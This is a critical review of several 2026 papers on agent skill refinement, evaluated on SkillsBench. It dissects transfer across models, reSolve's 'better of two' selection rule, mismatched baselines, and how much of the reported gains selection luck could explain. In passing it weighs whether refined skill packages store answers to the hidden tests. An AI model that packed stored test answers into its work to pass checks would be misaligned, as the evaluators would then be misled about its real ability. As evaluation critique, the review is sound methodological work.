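Zhang and colleagues also gave the skills that Opus 4.6 had refined to six other models, with three runs each. The last column adds scores for curated skills from SkillsBench's official leaderboard, which Liu and colleagues reproduce:

| Model | No skill | Skills refined by Opus 4.6 | Gain | Curated skills (leaderboard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 65.0% | 35.4 | 51.7% |
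| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 63.1% | 43.1 | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 54.5% | 44.1 | 30.1% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 8.4% | 50.8% | 42.4 | none |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.0% | 48.8% | 35.8 | none |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.9% | 43.1% | 38.2 | none |

These large gains are good evidence that a refined package doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. GPT-5.2 scored only 4.8 points higher with skills it had refined itself (69.8%) than with skills another model had refined. But the paper compares each of the six models only with its own score without a skill. On the leaderboard, curated skills added 22.0 points for GPT-5.2, 19.5 for Sonnet 4.5 and 21.3 for Haiku 4.5, so any good skill would probably have produced about half of the gain. The comparison for Haiku is the least reliable because it ran in different agent software on the leaderboard.

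Only the model changed in this test. The tasks, input files and hidden tests were the ones on which Opus had refined the skills, so a script with a stored answer would transfer perfectly. Running such a script takes little ability, yet Mistral Large 3 scored 28 points below Opus with the same packages, which suggests that most of them don't contain stored answers. This evidence is weak, because a poor agent may also fail to open the skill or run its script.

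### reSolve and the better of two scores

Liu and colleagues report 74.9% for reSolve on 86 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against 60.1% with curated skills and 30.6% with none. The method starts from the curated skill and refines it. At the end, a rule keeps whichever of the two skills scored better on each task, and the number of full passes in 258 runs depends heavily on that rule:

| Skill | Full passes | Share |
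|---|---|---|
| Curated | 148 | 57.4% |
| Refined package alone | 169 | 65.5% |
| Better of the two for each task | 188 | 72.9% |

The refined packages added 21 passes. The rule, which keeps the curated runs wherever refinement failed to improve on them, added another 19, nearly half of the total improvement. Liu and colleagues explain that the rule is why no task loses a pass. However, it selects on the same runs that are reported. A fair version would choose the skill with one set of runs and score it with another.

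Some of those 19 passes are legitimate. The search produced no package for nine tasks, so the "refined" agents worked on those without any skill. Anyone would go back to the curated skill for those tasks without needing a hidden score to decide.

Much of the rest may be luck, which could by itself produce a gain as large as that of Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model. Gemma's score rose from 36.2% with curated skills to 41.4%, with improvements on ten of the 86 tasks. If its refined and curated skills were equally good, and both worked half the time on 29 tasks, then in three runs each the refined skill would beat the curated one by chance on about ten of those 29. The rule would keep those wins and discard the losses, adding 5.3 points on average, compared with Gemma's actual gain of 5.2. The figure of 29 is plausible because that many toss-up tasks would give about 22 with mixed results, the same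 number DeepSeek-V4-Pro had with the curated skills. Gemma may still have gained something from refinement, but this result isn't enough to tell.

The rule also changes how to read reSolve's ablations, in which Liu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Average score | Loss as published | Loss against refined packages without the rule (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.9% | | |
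| No surrogate score for choosing survivors | 66.0% | 8.9 | about 2 |
| One chain of revisions, no parallel candidates | 59.4% | 15.5 | about 9 |
| No curated skill to start from | 44.0% | 30.9 | about 24 |

The single-chain version scored 59.4%, below the 60.1% of the curated skills. That can't happen under a rule that keeps the curated runs whenever they are better, so this version almost certainly ran without the rule. If the other two versions also ran without it, the published losses combine the effects of removing the part and removing the rule. The refined packages alone fully passed 65.5% of runs, and partial credit adds two to three points in the other conditions, so their average score was probably about 68%. Compared with that score, choosing survivors by surrogate score adds about two points, not the published 8.9, and one search per version is too few to show whether a two-point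 gain is real. Trying several candidates in parallel and starting from a good skill still matter.

The version without a curated skill is the closest to ordinary use, where nobody has written a good skill yet. It scored 44.0%, which is 13.4 points above the 30.6% that the same model reached with no skill in reSolve's own software. The paper's introduction makes this gain look larger by comparing the 44.0% with a no-skill score of 26.9% from the official leaderboard.

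A similar mismatch affects the claim that reSolve beats the best official score with curated skills, GPT-5.5's 67.3%. With the same curated skills, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 50.1% on the leaderboard and 60.1% in reSolve's software. Ten points therefore came from the agent software and its settings, before any refinement.

reSolve also lacks a baseline with an equal budget. Its search may run a fresh agent up to 12 times per task and check each result against the hidden tests. Someone who had those tests and needed only one correct set of files could run an agent with the curated skill repeatedly and keep the first output that passes. In three such runs, the curated skills produced at least one full pass on 68.6% of tasks, compared with 79.1% for the final packages. Nobody has reported the figure for 12 runs, which would probably be higher than 68.6%. Refinement has a clearer advantage when the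 same skill has to work again later.

### One set-up in three papers

OpenSkill is the only one of the three methods designed to work without hidden tests or curated skills. With Opus 4.6, it raised the average score on 84 SkillsBench tasks from 25.5% to 43.6%, and curated skills reached 44.5%. Since two of its authors also worked on CoEvoSkills, and both papers used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex, their baselines ought to agree. The official leaderboard offers a third measurement:

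| Agent and source | No skill | Curated skills | Refined skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | | | |
| Zhang and colleagues, 85 tasks | 30.6% | 53.5% | 71.1% |
| Yan and colleagues, 84 tasks | 25.5% | 44.5% | 43.6% |
| Official leaderboard, 87 tasks | 33.7% | 50.2% | none |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | | | |
| Zhang and colleagues, 85 tasks | 29.6% | not reported | 69.8% |
| Yan and colleagues, 84 tasks | 25.0% | 44.8% | 42.1% |
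| Official leaderboard, 87 tasks | 29.7% | 51.7% | none |

For Opus 4.6, the score without a skill varies by 8.2 points between sources, and the score with curated skills varies by 9.0. The papers used slightly different task sets, time limits and prompts, and the leaderboard gives partial credit on some tasks, so a difference of less than ten points between two papers means little. Comparing the gains measured within each source partly solves this, but the gains still differ. Curated skills added 22.9 points for Zhang and colleagues, 19.0 for Yan and colleagues and 16.5 on the leaderboard.

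The 27.5-point gap between the two refined scores is too large to come from differences in set-up alone. CoEvoSkills can rely on the verdict of the hidden tests, while OpenSkill relies mainly on its own verifier, which often passes skills that fail those tests. CoEvoSkills also starts with selected documents, while OpenSkill has to find its own on the web. On this evidence, a company without a test suite should expect a gain closer to OpenSkill's 18 points than to CoEvoSkills' 40. Running both methods on the same tasks would give a firmer answer, but Yan and colleagues did not include CoEvoSkills among their baselines.

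Their baselines were otherwise fairly strong. With Opus 4.6 as the agent, the best baseline was Anthropic's skill-creator, at 34.7%. OpenSkill's 8.9-point lead over it may understate the method's advantage, because the newer Opus 4.7 wrote skill-creator's skills. Skills written by one model don't always help another, however. When GPT-5.2 used skills that Opus 4.7 had written for a method called AutoSkill, its score fell from 25.0% to 11.2%. Yan and colleagues report that OpenSkill's own skills did transfer well when they gave skills written by Opus 4.6 to four weaker models.

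OpenSkill is also the only one of the three with results on other benchmarks, and its gains there were smaller. On ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science experiments, the score rose from 87.1% to 90.0% with Opus 4.6 and from 78.0% to 85.3% with GPT-5.2. On the SocialMaze puzzles, Opus 4.6 gained 1.1 points and GPT-5.2 gained 4.1. Part of the reason is that the agents were already good at these tasks. Li and colleagues measure skills by normalized gain, which allows for this:

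normalized gain = (score with skill − score without) / (100 − score without)

With Opus 4.6, OpenSkill closed 24% of the remaining gap to a perfect score on SkillsBench, 22% on ScienceWorld and 6% on SocialMaze. It helped little on SocialMaze because the puzzles there mostly require reasoning and give an agent few procedures to learn.

Yan and colleagues estimate that writing and evaluating skills for the 84 tasks cost about $1,800, or roughly $21 per task. They call the running times with and without a skill comparable, but they compare the median with a skill (368 seconds) to the mean without one (465 seconds). The mean with a skill was 845 seconds, 82% longer, because a few runs took very long.

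### What other groups found

Few outside tests of CoEvoSkills exist. The clearest is in VISE, which evaluated CoEvoSkills twice on SkillsBench and found a gain of about ten points over no skill, a quarter of the published 40.5. The agent without skills was stronger in those evaluations than in the published ones, which left less to gain, but the difference between the two gains is too large to attribute to that alone.

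*AlignEvoSkill* (2025) also uses CoEvoSkills as a baseline. The 2025 date must belong to an earlier version, because the text cites papers from 2026. It compares skill methods on three benchmarks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. These are all low-cost models, so the comparison tests how well the method transfers to other models, not whether the Opus 4.6 result can be reproduced. It describes CoEvoSkills as working without access to the hidden test cases, and a rerun that also withheld the pass-or-fail verdict would test a different method.

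Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) raise a broader challenge in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* They tested SkillOpt, GEPA and SkillAdam, three methods that improve one general skill for many tasks. All three use a gate like SkillOpt's, which keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a small development set. They started from the same hand-written skill, which tells the agent to check its work before claiming to be finished. The benchmarks covered terminal work, customer service and business workflows.

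On new tasks, the 16 skills the methods produced scored an average of 0.1 points above the starting skill. The gains reported on the methods' development sets were much larger, such as 3 to 17 points for SkillOpt and GEPA with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

To find out how much of those gains was luck, Zhou and colleagues calculated what each method would have reported if no edit had changed anything. They first estimated how often the starting skill solves each task. If it solved task v in s of n development runs, its success rate p on that task follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate:

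p ~ Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

The numbers a and b come from the starting skill's results over all tasks, and they keep a task that passed its only trial from being treated as certain to pass. A simulation then draws a pass rate for each task, uses that rate to randomly pass or fail each "candidate", which is just an unchanged copy of the starting skill, and applies the method's own gate. Repeating this many times gives the range of gains that selection alone can produce.

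A simpler calculation shows why the range is wide. With 30 development tasks and an agent that solves each one half the time, a skill's score has a standard deviation of 2.7 tasks, or nine percentage points. The best of six identical candidates will on average score nearly 12 points above its true rate. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which narrows the spread. In the simulations, the probability that unchanged candidates would match or exceed a reported gain ranged from 25% to 94% across the nine gains reported with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A gate that accepts any candidate with a higher score in one development run accepted an unchanged one 24% to 41% of the time. Requiring a higher score in a second run too cut that to between 6% and 17%, while keeping 55% to 94% of the edits that really solved two more tasks.

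These results do not contradict the large gains over no skill reported in the SkillOpt paper. When Zhou and colleagues started from a skill of only three words, SkillOpt and GEPA gained 18.3 and 19.4 points on the business workflows with GPT-6-Luna. These gains only brought them level with their runs that started from the hand-written skill. On customer service, they gained nothing even from the three-word start. Refinement seems to turn an empty skill into a decent one more reliably than it improves a decent one.

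reSolve points the other way, since its largest gains came from refining curated skills. The difference may lie in the tasks used for scoring. Liu and colleagues scored each skill on the task that had shaped it, and Zhou and colleagues scored theirs on tasks that the editor had never seen. A loop that finds the remaining bug in one task's skill can help a lot there and not at all elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test CoEvoSkills, and none of their three methods writes its own tests. Their findings on selection apply fully to reSolve's rule but only partly to CoEvoSkills' 71.1%, which comes from new runs. They also found that the refined skills made agents read about 16% more input on the same tasks, because about half of the added rules were instructions to re-check work. Each check takes extra turns, and in every turn the software sends the whole conversation to the model again. A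 surrogate verifier could easily increase this extra input, because toughening its tests after every pass pushes the generator to add more checks.

### Results from older models

Most of these results come from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. On the leaderboard, the score without a skill rose from 29.7% for GPT-5.2 to 46.8% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, and from 33.7% for Opus 4.6 to 43.0% for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. To gain 40.5 points in Codex, GPT-5.5 would need a pass rate of 87%, far above anything published on SkillsBench.

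Curated skills still help the newer models. They raised GPT-5.5's score from 46.8% to 66.5% in Codex and from 51.5% to 67.3% in the open-source software OpenHands. The OpenHands score is within four points of CoEvoSkills' 71.1%. Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4 points in OpenHands, so more capable models don't always benefit equally from skills.

The other models that received CoEvoSkills' refined skills, such as DeepSeek V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are older or weaker still, and their large gains may partly reflect how little they could do without help. reSolve used a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhou and colleagues used the newest models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, and found that refinement added almost nothing on new tasks. However, their methods and benchmarks differ too much from those of the other studies to attribute this result to the models. Only rerunning CoEvoSkills with a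 current model, the same documents for every condition and new input files for the final score would show how much of the 40.5 points would remain.
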